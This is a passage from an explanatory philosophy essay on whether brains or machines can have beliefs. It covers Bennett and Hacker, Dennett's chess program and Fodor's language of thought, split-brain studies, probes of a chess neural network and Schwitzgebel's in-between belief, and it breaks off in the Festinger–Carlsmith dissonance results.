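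4. So the sentence "her brain believes that the cat is under the sofa" makes no sense.
5. A sentence that makes no sense cannot be true, so it cannot explain anything.
6. So no experiment could discover that her brain believes this, and saying so does not help to explain why she looks under the sofa.

Bennett and Hacker compare the brain to the engines of an aeroplane. The aeroplane flies and its engines do not, although it could not fly without them. Flying is purely mechanical, so people can deny that a part does what the whole does without believing in an immaterial soul.

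But the comparison doesn't show that believing is like flying, because some words apply to both a whole and its parts. An aeroplane is hot, heavy and noisy, and so are its engines. Bennett and Hacker accept that a leg can hurt and a head can itch, so even some psychological words apply to parts of an animal. Their case therefore depends on the second premise, about what believing requires.

Bennett and Hacker think that neuroscientists inherited the error from Descartes. Leading neuroscientists of the early and middle twentieth century, such as Charles Sherrington and John Eccles, openly believed in immaterial minds. Their successors gave up the immaterial mind but attributed most of its functions to the brain. Schaal (2005) reports in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* that Bennett and Hacker conclude that neuroscientific theory is still largely dualistic, even though neuroscientists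 equate the mind with the workings of the brain.

Bennett and Hacker go further than Aristotle, who accepted that a man thinks "with his soul". They deny that people think with their brains in the way they see with their eyes. This is awkward for philosophers who appeal to ordinary usage, since people tell one another to use their brains. Bennett and Hacker could reply that this is only an idiom.

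### Pain and the frog

Daniel Dennett, who had studied with Ryle, drew a related distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) between "personal" explanations, which concern what a person does, and "subpersonal" explanations, which concern how the person's parts work. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away because it hurts. If someone asks how she could tell that it hurt, or that the pain was in her hand, she has no further answer. She didn't work it out from anything. Dennett thinks that personal explanations end here. Anyone who wants to know more must ask how signals travel from the skin to the spinal cord and brain and make the muscles contract. That subpersonal explanation mentions nerve signals but no pains, because for Dennett pain is not a property of the brain.

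Bennett and Hacker agree with Dennett that brains are not in pain, but they reject his reason, that pains are "non-mechanical" and brain processes are mechanical. A clock keeps time by entirely mechanical means, yet the whole clock keeps time, not one of its parts. They are right that Dennett's distinction, which is between kinds of explanation, differs from theirs, which is about which things a word applies to. Someone can therefore accept Dennett's distinction and still use words like "guess" and "represent" in subpersonal explanations, as Dennett later did.

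John McDowell, in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), thought that Dennett had stopped respecting his own distinction. His example comes from "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), a physiology paper by Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues, who recorded from nerve fibres leading out of a frog's eye. They found some that responded when a small dark object moved across part of the frog's view. It is natural to say that such a fibre tells the brain about a fly. McDowell accepts this as a useful way of talking that treats the fibre *as if* it carried a message.

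But he also asks what the frog's eye tells the frog, and he answers that it tells the frog nothing. The frog sees the fly; it doesn't receive a report from its eye and conclude that there must be a fly. If anything informs the frog about flies, it is the frog's surroundings, not its eye.

McDowell distinguishes what it is for a frog to see a fly from what enables it to do so, which includes its nerve fibres. This is a good way to avoid turning the frog into a spectator of its own nerves. It is harder to see why the content of the nerve signal must be merely "as if". The fibres may respond in the same way to a black pellet, and a biologist might say that the signal was wrong. McDowell would say that the pellet fooled the frog, not the fibre. He may be right, but the distinction between seeing and what enables it does not prove it.

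### Dennett and Crane: reduced senses

Dennett replied to Bennett and Hacker that nobody should credit a brain with "fully-fledged" belief. But he thought processes in parts of the brain are strikingly like guessing, deciding and believing, and that scientists knowingly stretch those words to cover them. A young child can sort of believe that her daddy is a doctor without understanding much about doctors. Similarly, part of someone's brain might sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead.

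Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can at least say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office, whereas part of a brain can do neither. They joke that a brain is also "sort of" an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. Their comparison shows that Dennett's reply is incomplete, because he needs to say which features of belief the brain part shares.

He could fill the gap with the right evidence. Suppose experimenters found a group of cells that became active when the girl saw the cat run under the sofa, stayed active while the cat was hidden, and stopped when she saw it leave. Suppose also that she looked in the wrong place when they silenced the cells. The cells' activity would depend on what she had seen, keep a record of it and guide her search, as her belief does. Oceans share none of these features. Bennett and Hacker could still say that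 the experimenters had found only what enables *her* to believe something. That seems right, and saying that the cells "sort of believe" would add little to the finding. But we could reasonably say that the cells represent where the cat is.

Tim Crane defends this more modest kind of talk in "The Mental States of Persons and Their Brains" (2015). He argues that neuroscientists need not be confused when they say that the brain represents the world, and he explains what they might mean by comparing such claims to models in science. He thinks we also use models when we describe people's beliefs. Just as a physicist may treat a planet as a point, we use one neat proposition, such as that the cat is under the sofa, to describe a much messier state of mind. Someone can accept all this and still hold that only the girl believes anything.

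### Searle: consciousness in the brain

John Searle replied more boldly that consciousness occurs in the brain, as digestion occurs in the stomach. He also denied that this view confuses a part with a whole, because the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person. If the mistake were to ascribe thought to a part, we should be able to correct it by ascribing thought to the whole body, but we don't say that bodies think either.

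Bennett and Hacker reply that the relevant whole is the living human being, and that Jack's brain is part of Jack just as his legs are. This answers the point about bodies. They also object to Searle's description of people as embodied brains, because it implies that a 160-pound man really weighs about three pounds, the weight of his brain.

Their reply about digestion is weaker. They say that surgeons who open a stomach can see food being digested there, but that anyone who wants to see thinking should look at a chess player, not at the player's brain. Yet someone watching the woman on the park bench would see very little of her thinking either.

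Searle's other objection is that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. They deny this, because they accept that people can be in pain without showing it. They claim only that the word "pain" makes no sense when applied to something that could never behave as if it were in pain. But facts about how we learn the word are not enough to support this claim. To return to Sellars's example, physicists can make sense of a positron that no detector could ever reach.

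### Figdor: deciding without people

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor rejects the suggestion that scientists use psychological words for parts of brains in a reduced or metaphorical sense. She argues that the words can apply literally, and that people no longer set the standard for what counts as deciding. Her evidence includes mathematical models that scientists developed to describe people and then used for other things.

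One of these is the drift-diffusion model of choosing between two options, such as whether some dots on a screen are moving left or right. It works as follows:

1. A running total starts between an upper and a lower limit.
2. At each moment, evidence for "left" raises the total and evidence for "right" lowers it. Random noise also pushes it up or down.
3. The choice is "left" if the total reaches the upper limit first and "right" if it reaches the lower one first.

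The model predicts that choices will be slower and less accurate when the evidence is weak. People judging dots behave this way, and so do fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour. Researchers have also fitted similar models to the activity of nerve cells. Figdor thinks such models reveal what deciding is, and that a fly or group of cells that fits one therefore literally decides.

Two things that fit the same equation need not do all the same things. One equation can describe both a weight bobbing on a spring and a current in an electrical circuit. Both literally oscillate, but only the weight bobs. Similarly, the drift-diffusion model may show that people and groups of cells both add up evidence until it reaches a limit, but whether both also decide depends on whether deciding involves anything more. A juror who reaches a verdict can give reasons for it, reconsider it and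 be blamed if it is careless, but the cells can do none of these things. Figdor's argument therefore supports the claim that cells add up evidence better than the claim that they decide. It gives even less support to the claim that they believe, because nobody has a comparably simple model of believing.

### What usage can settle

Bennett and Hacker hold that whether brains think is "a philosophical question, not a scientific one" (quoted in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). They accept that scientists may introduce new concepts, but they object that neuroscientists intend to use the old ones and then misuse them.

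Neighbouring cells in the visual part of the brain respond to neighbouring points in a person's view, so scientists say that the brain contains maps. Bennett and Hacker object that a mapping is not a map, because nothing in the brain can read it or knows the conventions of map-making. Their objection is fair against anyone who imagines an inner map-reader. But a scientist who means only that the cells are arranged in this orderly way, and that later stages of processing depend on the arrangement, has made no mistake.

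Bennett and Hacker also accept that stretching a concept is often useful in science. Their example is the comparison of electricity with flowing water, which led to a mathematical theory that scientists could test. By this standard, we can't tell whether a new use of "believe" or "represent" is a good one until we see what scientists do with it. "A sound that nobody could hear" may once have seemed a contradiction, but physicists had good reason to speak of ultrasound once they found the same kind of vibration above the range of human hearing. So even if present usage shows that a sentence has no clear meaning yet, someone may later have a good reason to give it one.

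Even so, someone may use a word in a new sense and draw conclusions that follow only from the old one. If a scientist says that your brain decided to move before you did, meaning only that some activity in your brain came first, it does not follow that something other than you made the decision.

### One patient, two hemispheres

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry had found in animals that after such an operation each hemisphere had "its independent mental sphere", as The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome* recounts. In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga began to test human patients.

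Their method relies on the way the brain divides its work. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a classic version:

1. The patient looks straight ahead while the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right.
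2. "Hot" goes to the right hemisphere and "dog" to the left.
3. When the experimenter asks what the word was, the patient says "dog".
4. When the experimenter asks for a drawing with the left hand, the patient draws a fire.

The patient never reports a hot dog. An article from UC Santa Barbara describes a similar result with touch. Patients can't name a comb in their left hand, but they will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

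Bennett and Hacker think we add nothing to the facts about which fibres the surgeons cut and which hemisphere does what if we say that the right hemisphere saw "hot", the left saw "dog" and neither knew what the other had seen. They could say instead that the *patient* can draw what was on the left but cannot name it. Knowing something normally involves many abilities, and these patients have lost the usual connection between some of them.

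This describes a single failure well, but the right hemisphere supports a group of abilities that work together. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, point out that patients can match pictures shown on the left with written or spoken words, remember them for later comparison and act on them appropriately, without being able to say what they saw. Something here behaves rather like a human being, so Wittgenstein's remark doesn't clearly exclude a second thinker. But the candidate is a hemisphere together with the eyes that supply it and the hand it controls, so the case doesn't support the claim that a region of an intact person's brain has beliefs of its own.

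### Does the surgery leave one mind or two?

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. The patients could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right, which fits the classic picture. But wherever a shape appeared, they knew it was there and reported its position, orientation and identity much better than chance. It made no difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right, even when they were highly confident. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

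If they are right, there is still one person who sees both shapes, though without being able to compare them. This would suit Ryle and Aristotle very well. But Volz and colleagues offer other explanations:

- One hemisphere might pass hints to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which they call cross-cueing. An earlier patient, L.B., could name numbers that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger ones. He admitted that he was silently counting up until a number "stood out".
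- Either hemisphere can control either hand for simple pointing.
- Rough information about position might travel through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeons had left intact.

The two groups also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that information about position, but not identity, crossed between the hemispheres, whereas Pinto and colleagues report above-chance recognition of identity as well.

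Bekir and colleagues tested four more patients, three with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, B.T., who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other hand. T.J., whose operation was complete, was right in all 26 trials on the same hand but in only 4 of 30 across hands. She also said that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand.

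All three patients with complete cuts had trouble when a task required information to cross between the hemispheres, but one of them, N.R., arranged coloured blocks equally well with both hands. Many of the tests had only a few trials, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single score. B.T. had no such trouble on any task. He correctly located touches across hands in all ten trials, although the researchers had expected his remaining fibres to help only with vision.

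Brain scans also support this. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts, whereas complete cuts severely disrupted this coordination. Bekir and colleagues tested B.T. about six years after his operation, so his brain may have had time to reorganise around the remaining fibres. His case suggests that even a very large cut need not leave a part of the brain acting on its own.

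The dispute about complete cuts continues. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) symposium, Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients had repeated Pinto's task with eye tracking, and that he had found no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, still argued that the surgery does not necessarily create two conscious agents. Christof Koch argued for two minds, but his argument depends on the theory that predicts them.

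The answer may also depend on what we mean by "one mind". *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021) distinguishes unity of action from unity of experience and suggests that a patient's consciousness might be partly unified. Miller's result counts against unified control, but a patient could have two centres of control without two completely separate streams of experience.

In a more drastic operation, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain and leave much of it in the skull. *Default mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that these hemispheres keep a pattern of activity that the researchers consider necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. On Bennett and Hacker's view, there should be nothing to find out about whether such a hemisphere is conscious, because it cannot behave. Yet a surgeon who wonders whether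 it might feel something seems to be asking an intelligible question. If so, their second premise is too strong for consciousness. The premise is more plausible for belief, because it is much harder to say what would make it true that the isolated hemisphere believes the operation went well.

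## The chess program: a belief with no matching inner sentence

A chess program's engineers can list every instruction and stored item in it, which nobody can do for a disconnected hemisphere. Daniel Dennett relied on this in an objection to Fodor's theory of belief. He described a program that seemed to believe something about queens, although it contained no statement of that belief.

### The rival program

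The example comes near the end of "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett's review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of one chess program had told Dennett what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the most powerful piece, but bringing it out early is often a mistake, because the opponent can bring out weaker pieces while threatening it. The remark helped predict the rival program's play, since the designer could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, none of the program's explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

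Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's suggestion for how this could happen. The program might prefer aggressive moves and also moves with its less valuable pieces. Early in a game, these pieces can seldom do anything aggressive, so the queen tends to come out anyway.

### Sentences in the belief box

Fodor held that people think in an inner code, the language of thought, which has symbols and grammar but isn't a spoken language like English. "The Persistence of the Attitudes", the first chapter of his *Psychosemantics* (1987), gives a crude version of the theory. To believe that it will rain is to have in your "belief box" a symbol that means that it will rain, and to hope that it will rain is to have the same symbol in your "hope box". The boxes stand for the different effects that beliefs and hopes have, not places in the head.

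Fodor's main argument is that the theory explains how a physical process can also be good reasoning. Suppose a machine contains the strings "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains". Whenever it has one string of the form "if A, B" and another that matches A, it adds B, so it produces "the match is off". The machine responds only to the shapes of the strings, as a lock responds to the shape of a key. But if the first two strings are true, the third must be true too. Fodor thought no other available theory could explain how one thought can both cause another and give a reason for it.

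Some experimental evidence supports inner items with a grammar. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, discuss a card-sorting task in which people who have to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to make a pile of cards that are not diamonds and not hearts. The two piles contain the same cards, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the "nots" in the second group's representation of the task. Dennett, who knew of similar results, accepted that they establish something that works rather like a representation. The results are weaker evidence for a special inner code, since the sorters may just be repeating the instructions to themselves in English.

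The chess program is a problem for Fodor because it seems to have a belief without a matching inner sentence. He recognised that this was more serious than the case of a belief that someone has but isn't using, because the program does act on the principle of getting its queen out early, game after game.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett thinks the designer's remark can be true without an inner sentence to match it. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the electronics will do. Someone taking the design stance uses knowledge of how the program works. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the computer as an agent with beliefs and goals and asks what such an agent would do next. An opponent at the board usually has time only for the intentional stance, which doesn't give exact predictions.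 Dennett says in a footnote to *Real Patterns* that it usually lets someone rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave about three out of thirty.

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett proposed that something believes that snow is white if and only if we can predictively attribute that belief to it. He admitted that this looks circular but thought it would be informative if we had a systematic way of making such attributions. He didn't expect believers to have a physical feature in common. A grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all register ten o'clock, and no physical feature they share explains why.

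He also imagined two robots. Ruth's internal processes copy those of a woman called Mary, while Sally has an equivalent program that computes differently. If Mary believes something, Dennett says, then so do Ruth and Sally, because attributing the belief predicts each one's behaviour equally well. He adds that a computer program is just a very complicated specification of a multi-track disposition, since it determines what the machine would do under a huge range of conditions. On this view, Fodor's favourite comparison, between minds and computers, supports Ryle's appeal to dispositions.

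A critic who accepts all this could still call such beliefs useful fictions. Dennett (1991) answers this objection in *Real Patterns* with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits, but giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

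We can apply the same test to the rival program's games. "It brings its queen out early, except in these four games" is much shorter than a list of all its opening moves, so the designer had found a real pattern despite the exceptions. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful to know about when you want to stop a bookcase falling over, even though they are not extra pieces of matter inside things. He calls this position "mild realism", in contrast to Fodor's view that the pattern must ultimately consist of formulae in the brain.

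The compression test shows that the pattern is real, but not that it is a belief. Kepler's laws describe the planets' paths very briefly, and nobody concludes that planets believe Kepler's laws. Chandler suggests on Dennett's behalf that the program's behaviour has a function, whereas a planet's motion has none, and that it would be better to say that the program *wants* its queen out early. But the rival's designers presumably wanted it to win, so bringing the queen out early sounds more like an unintended fault than a function. Dennett could answer more simply that treating a planet as an agent adds nothing to what physics already predicts, whereas treating the program as an agent lets its opponent make predictions that he could not work out from the electronics in time.

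### One position

Fodor accepted that the program contained no sentence about getting the queen out early. He replied that a machine's rules don't all have to be written down inside it, and some can't be. A computer whose principles were all just written down would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the principles chalked on it. But he insisted, under the motto "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation," that the machine must explicitly represent whatever it reasons about, which in chess means actual and possible states of the board.

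A simplified version of Cummins's program shows the difference. Suppose that it is playing White, and that each side has begun by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares forward. The program then chooses its second move as follows:

1. It has a record of the board with an entry for each square. One entry puts the white queen on d1, and another puts a black pawn on e5.
2. White has 29 legal moves. For each of them, the program makes a new record of how the board would look afterwards.
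3. On each new record, it counts the enemy pieces and pawns that the moved piece would attack. A knight on f3 would attack one pawn. A queen on g4 would attack two, and a queen on h5 would attack three.
4. It chooses the move with the highest count. If two moves tie, it chooses the one that uses the less valuable piece.
5. It moves the queen to h5.

Black can now defend the pawn on e5 with a knight and soon attack the queen with another pawn, and the chase has begun.

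The program reasons about the records in the first two steps, so Fodor's theory requires them to be explicit. If someone changed the entry for e5 from "black pawn" to "empty", the count for h5 would drop from three to two. Fodor's theory allows the rules for counting and choosing to be written as instructions that the machine looks up or built into its circuits. "Get the queen out early" is neither a record nor a rule. An engineer who wanted to stop the program from bringing its queen out early would have no such entry to delete and would have to change how it scores moves.

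Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue against dispositionalism that a disposition to behave needs an event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. The chess program has such an event, a count of three attacked pawns, but the count is not about the merits of bringing the queen out early. So even if each act needs an inner trigger, the trigger need not have the content of the belief we use to predict the act.

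Fodor's reply deals with the chess program by narrowing his theory. He now requires an inner sentence only when a thought is an episode in a mental process. For a belief that isn't occurrent, he requires only a disposition to produce such a sentence. A stored sentence might give someone that disposition, but the theory no longer needs a separate one for every belief. Dennett had pointed out in his review that a weaker theory of this sort would bring back the dispositions that Fodor claimed to have given up. They are not quite Ryle's dispositions, because Fodor, like Sellars, means a readiness to have inner episodes rather than a readiness to act in certain ways, such as skating warily.

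Fodor thought it normal for a scientific theory to fit only the central cases exactly. The water in a river isn't pure H₂O, but chemists still showed that common sense was right that rivers contain water. In his 1988 review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett offered genes as a less comfortable comparison. Treating the genes of classical genetics as straightforward pieces of DNA was very fruitful, but the molecular details may turn out to match the classical picture so badly that, strictly speaking, there are no such genes. Which comparison suits belief better depends partly on how many of our beliefs lack inner sentences of their own.

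### Zebras and planets

A great many beliefs could lack a matching inner sentence. Dennett pointed out that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. He guessed that this had never occurred to his readers before, yet they already believed it. They were not born with this belief, and it is hard to imagine that they worked it out at some point in childhood, even unconsciously.

Fodor answers that people believe such things only dispositionally. He suggested that someone's dispositional beliefs include everything that follows from their occurrent beliefs by principles of inference that they explicitly accept. This counts too much as belief. A mathematician who has the axioms of number theory in mind and explicitly accepts the usual rules of proof would already believe every theorem that follows, including one she has spent ten years trying to refute. Counting only what a person would *readily*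 infer is more plausible, but readiness comes in degrees.

Eric Schwitzgebel uses this against representationalism in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). Suppose you believe there are eight planets. Do you also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, or fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare probably had too low an estimate of the number? Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Tacit Belief. Representationalists have to say which of these many nearly redundant representations a person has stored. Dispositionalists only have to describe what the person is ready to say, expect and be surprised by.

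Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that Schwitzgebel's questions have answers and that psychologists could look for them. Other things being equal, people should take longer to infer something than to retrieve it. So if you have stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", you should be quicker to judge that the first is true.

They caution that response times alone won't settle whether someone has stored a particular belief. You might take longer to remember an old password than to judge whether there have been more Presidents Bush than there are atoms in the universe, even though you have stored the password and have never considered the other question. The planets example raises a similar difficulty. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart, so they might agree that there are fewer than 127 planets sooner than they agree that there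 are fewer than nine, without having stored either belief. Experimenters would need to compare sentences of equal difficulty. They might, for example, teach one group a fact directly, teach another only the premises for it, and then time both groups on the same question.

Such a test could show that a belief has its own stored representation. That would be good evidence against the view that nothing is stored, but a dispositionalist need not hold that view. The test could not show that people fail to believe what they have to infer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat only stored representations as literally believed, so on their view most of us did not literally believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats until somebody mentioned it. They accept that their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what, and they prefer to rely on the science. That is a reasonable way to choose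 a technical term for psychologists. But in the ordinary sense of "believe", a person who would have laughed at a documentary about zebras in overcoats already believed that zebras don't wear them.

### Looking inside a chess network

Engineers wrote the rules of the program that Dennett described, so they knew what was in it. The strongest chess programs now use neural networks, which learn their strategy from huge numbers of games. Researchers therefore have to find out whether such a network explicitly represents the board or future moves.

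Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports that in 2022 McGrath and colleagues found that simple probes could read traditional chess concepts, such as "attacks" and "material advantage" (having more, or more valuable, pieces than the opponent).

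Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planned moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. They examined the policy network, the part that suggests moves, without the search, so the network itself had to have learned any looking ahead they found. In some positions, they found representations of future moves in the best line of play. A probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

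A probe's success doesn't by itself show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A powerful enough classifier could work out the best move from a plain record of the board, as a grandmaster could from a photograph, even though the photograph contains no plan. But Jenner and colleagues used a simple probe, and also found that these representations help cause the network's choice of move. This makes it much more likely that the network uses them.

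Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how the same network looks further ahead. He found that it can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for different future moves. He also found evidence that it considers several possible lines of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

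These studies found representations of particular moves and positions, which correspond to the records in the worked example. They did not find a general maxim about queens, which is the inner item Dennett said was missing. The findings fit Fodor's claim that a chess player's inner processes must work on explicit representations of possible states of play, since a network developed something of the kind without anybody designing it to. But the results don't show that these representations have a grammar, like sentences in a language of thought. A probe can read a move from a pattern of activity whether or not the pattern has separate parts for the piece and the square.

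A network could also contain something closer to a maxim. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared in the opening whenever a network was about to bring out its queen. Suppose also that when they suppressed the pattern, the queen stayed on its starting square and the network otherwise played as before. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" would then have an inner counterpart in that network, as it does not in Cummins's program. An opponent who knew nothing about how either machine worked inside could make the remark about both and attack their queens accordingly. Even in the network, it would be strange to say that the pattern thinks queens should come out early, since the designer made the remark about the program, which plays the game.

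## Juliet: sincere words against habitual behaviour

The rival chess program played consistently, so its opponent could easily say what it "thought" about queens. People are often less consistent. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all the races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A clever comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student, although her black students make such comments as often as the others. Her bias also affects her grading. Juliet may know this and try to correct it, but she can't watch herself all the time, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

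Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent? Schwitzgebel thinks neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she believes both this and the opposite, because she has stored two conflicting representations.

### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's usual example of a belief is that there is beer in the fridge. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) lists three kinds of disposition that go with it. Behavioural dispositions include going to the fridge when you want a beer. Phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience, include feeling surprised to find the fridge empty. Cognitive dispositions include being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. You have the belief if your own dispositions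 match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he notes that nobody could list everything a smart person is disposed to do and think. Yet we recognise smart people without such a list.

Some mismatches between belief and behaviour don't count against ascribing the belief. Ryle's skater may believe that the ice is thin and fail to warn the other skaters because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. But if we could excuse every mismatch, we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation linking the belief to behaviour useless. Juliet has no good excuse of this kind, since nothing blocks her view of the essays she marks and she doesn't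 want to mark them unfairly.

### "In-between" as a complete answer

Suppose Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Once a careful speaker has said where she is honest and where she isn't, there is nothing to add about whether she is *really* honest. Schwitzgebel treats Juliet's belief the same way. He says that she is in between believing and not believing, and that describing her dispositions in detail answers the question of whether she believes.

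We can still give short answers when we need them. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, it is fair to say that she doesn't believe this.

People accept similar answers about height, though this one may sound like a refusal to answer. If someone knows that a man is five foot eleven and still asks whether he is tall, they are asking about the word "tall". The comparison doesn't explain why Juliet's dispositions divide as they do, which is a question for psychologists.

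Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler give a simpler verdict. They say that Juliet believes in equality, because belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls automatic and habitual responses "aliefs", so on her view Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. If you switch to a new car park, you may head towards it after work without having to think about it. He adds that Juliet's sincere judgement may owe as much to her liberal politics as to the research.

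He also cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically during Barack Obama's presidential campaign. This is weak support, because Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek looked at hundreds of thousands of online tests from around the same period and reported in 2010 that racial attitudes had barely changed. The car park example is better evidence that habits can adjust to the facts.

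David Hunter's approach implies that Juliet believes the racist claim and is alienated from her own belief. Schwitzgebel would pick this answer if forced to, since her students and colleagues mostly have to deal with her everyday behaviour. But it leaves out what she would defend in an argument and what she concludes when she thinks hard. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that people in such cases switch from one belief to the other as their circumstances change. This doesn't settle what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither. It also can't account for her marking down a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

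### Two stores

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people keep their beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, which may contradict one another. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were more or less parallel. If these beliefs were in different stores, his mind could use each on different occasions without comparing them.

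On this account, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in a store that she uses for speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief in a store that guides her quick reactions. Schwitzgebel had asked whether it adds anything except confusion to say that she believes both. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it describes what information her mind contains and how her mind is organised. The two views have different implications in several situations:

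| Situation | Schwitzgebel | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet is mowing the lawn | She is still in between, because her dispositions are the same | She still has both beliefs in storage |
| She undervalues an essay whose conclusion she accepts | She shows two sides of a mixed profile | Two processes are using different stores at once |
| A colleague shows her that her grading is biased | What she does depends on the rest of her profile | Both beliefs become active, the clash is unpleasant, and she takes an easy way out |
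| Her habits improve over ten years | She gradually comes to match the egalitarian stereotype | Fewer processes can reach the racist belief, or she loses it |

The theory of fragments has its best chance of proving useful in the row about the colleague, because there the theory implies something about Juliet that we didn't put into the story. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the same idea to another of Schwitzgebel's characters, a mother who half suspects that her son smokes marijuana and is harsh about a friend whose child smokes it. They explain her harshness by saying that she activates both of her conflicting beliefs and relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else.

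But Juliet's responses don't divide as neatly as their account suggests. She has a gut reaction against open displays of racism, so some of her quick, unplanned responses are egalitarian. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that those responses draw on the egalitarian store too, or they could add a third. But if they adjust the stores whenever Juliet does something unexpected, they are only redescribing her behaviour. They need independent evidence of where the boundaries between the stores lie.

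They also need a reason to call both stored items beliefs. Schwitzgebel points out that the early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes. He thinks a *person* believes a representation only if it is connected with much of the rest of her mind, and that partial connections would again leave her in between believing and not believing. He is also wary of saying that one part of Juliet believes in equality and another doesn't, since we would then have to explain how the parts communicate and how many attitudes they share.

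### A dollar for a lie

The prediction about Juliet's discomfort comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs and try to resolve the conflict, often in the easiest way.

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students at Stanford an hour of dull chores, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the chores had been fun. He paid them either $1 or $20 for this. Finally, all the students rated how enjoyable the chores had been, from −5 to +5. There were twenty students in each group, and their average ratings were:

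- −0.45 for students who told no lie and received no money
- −0.05 for students who received $20
- +1.35 for students who received $1

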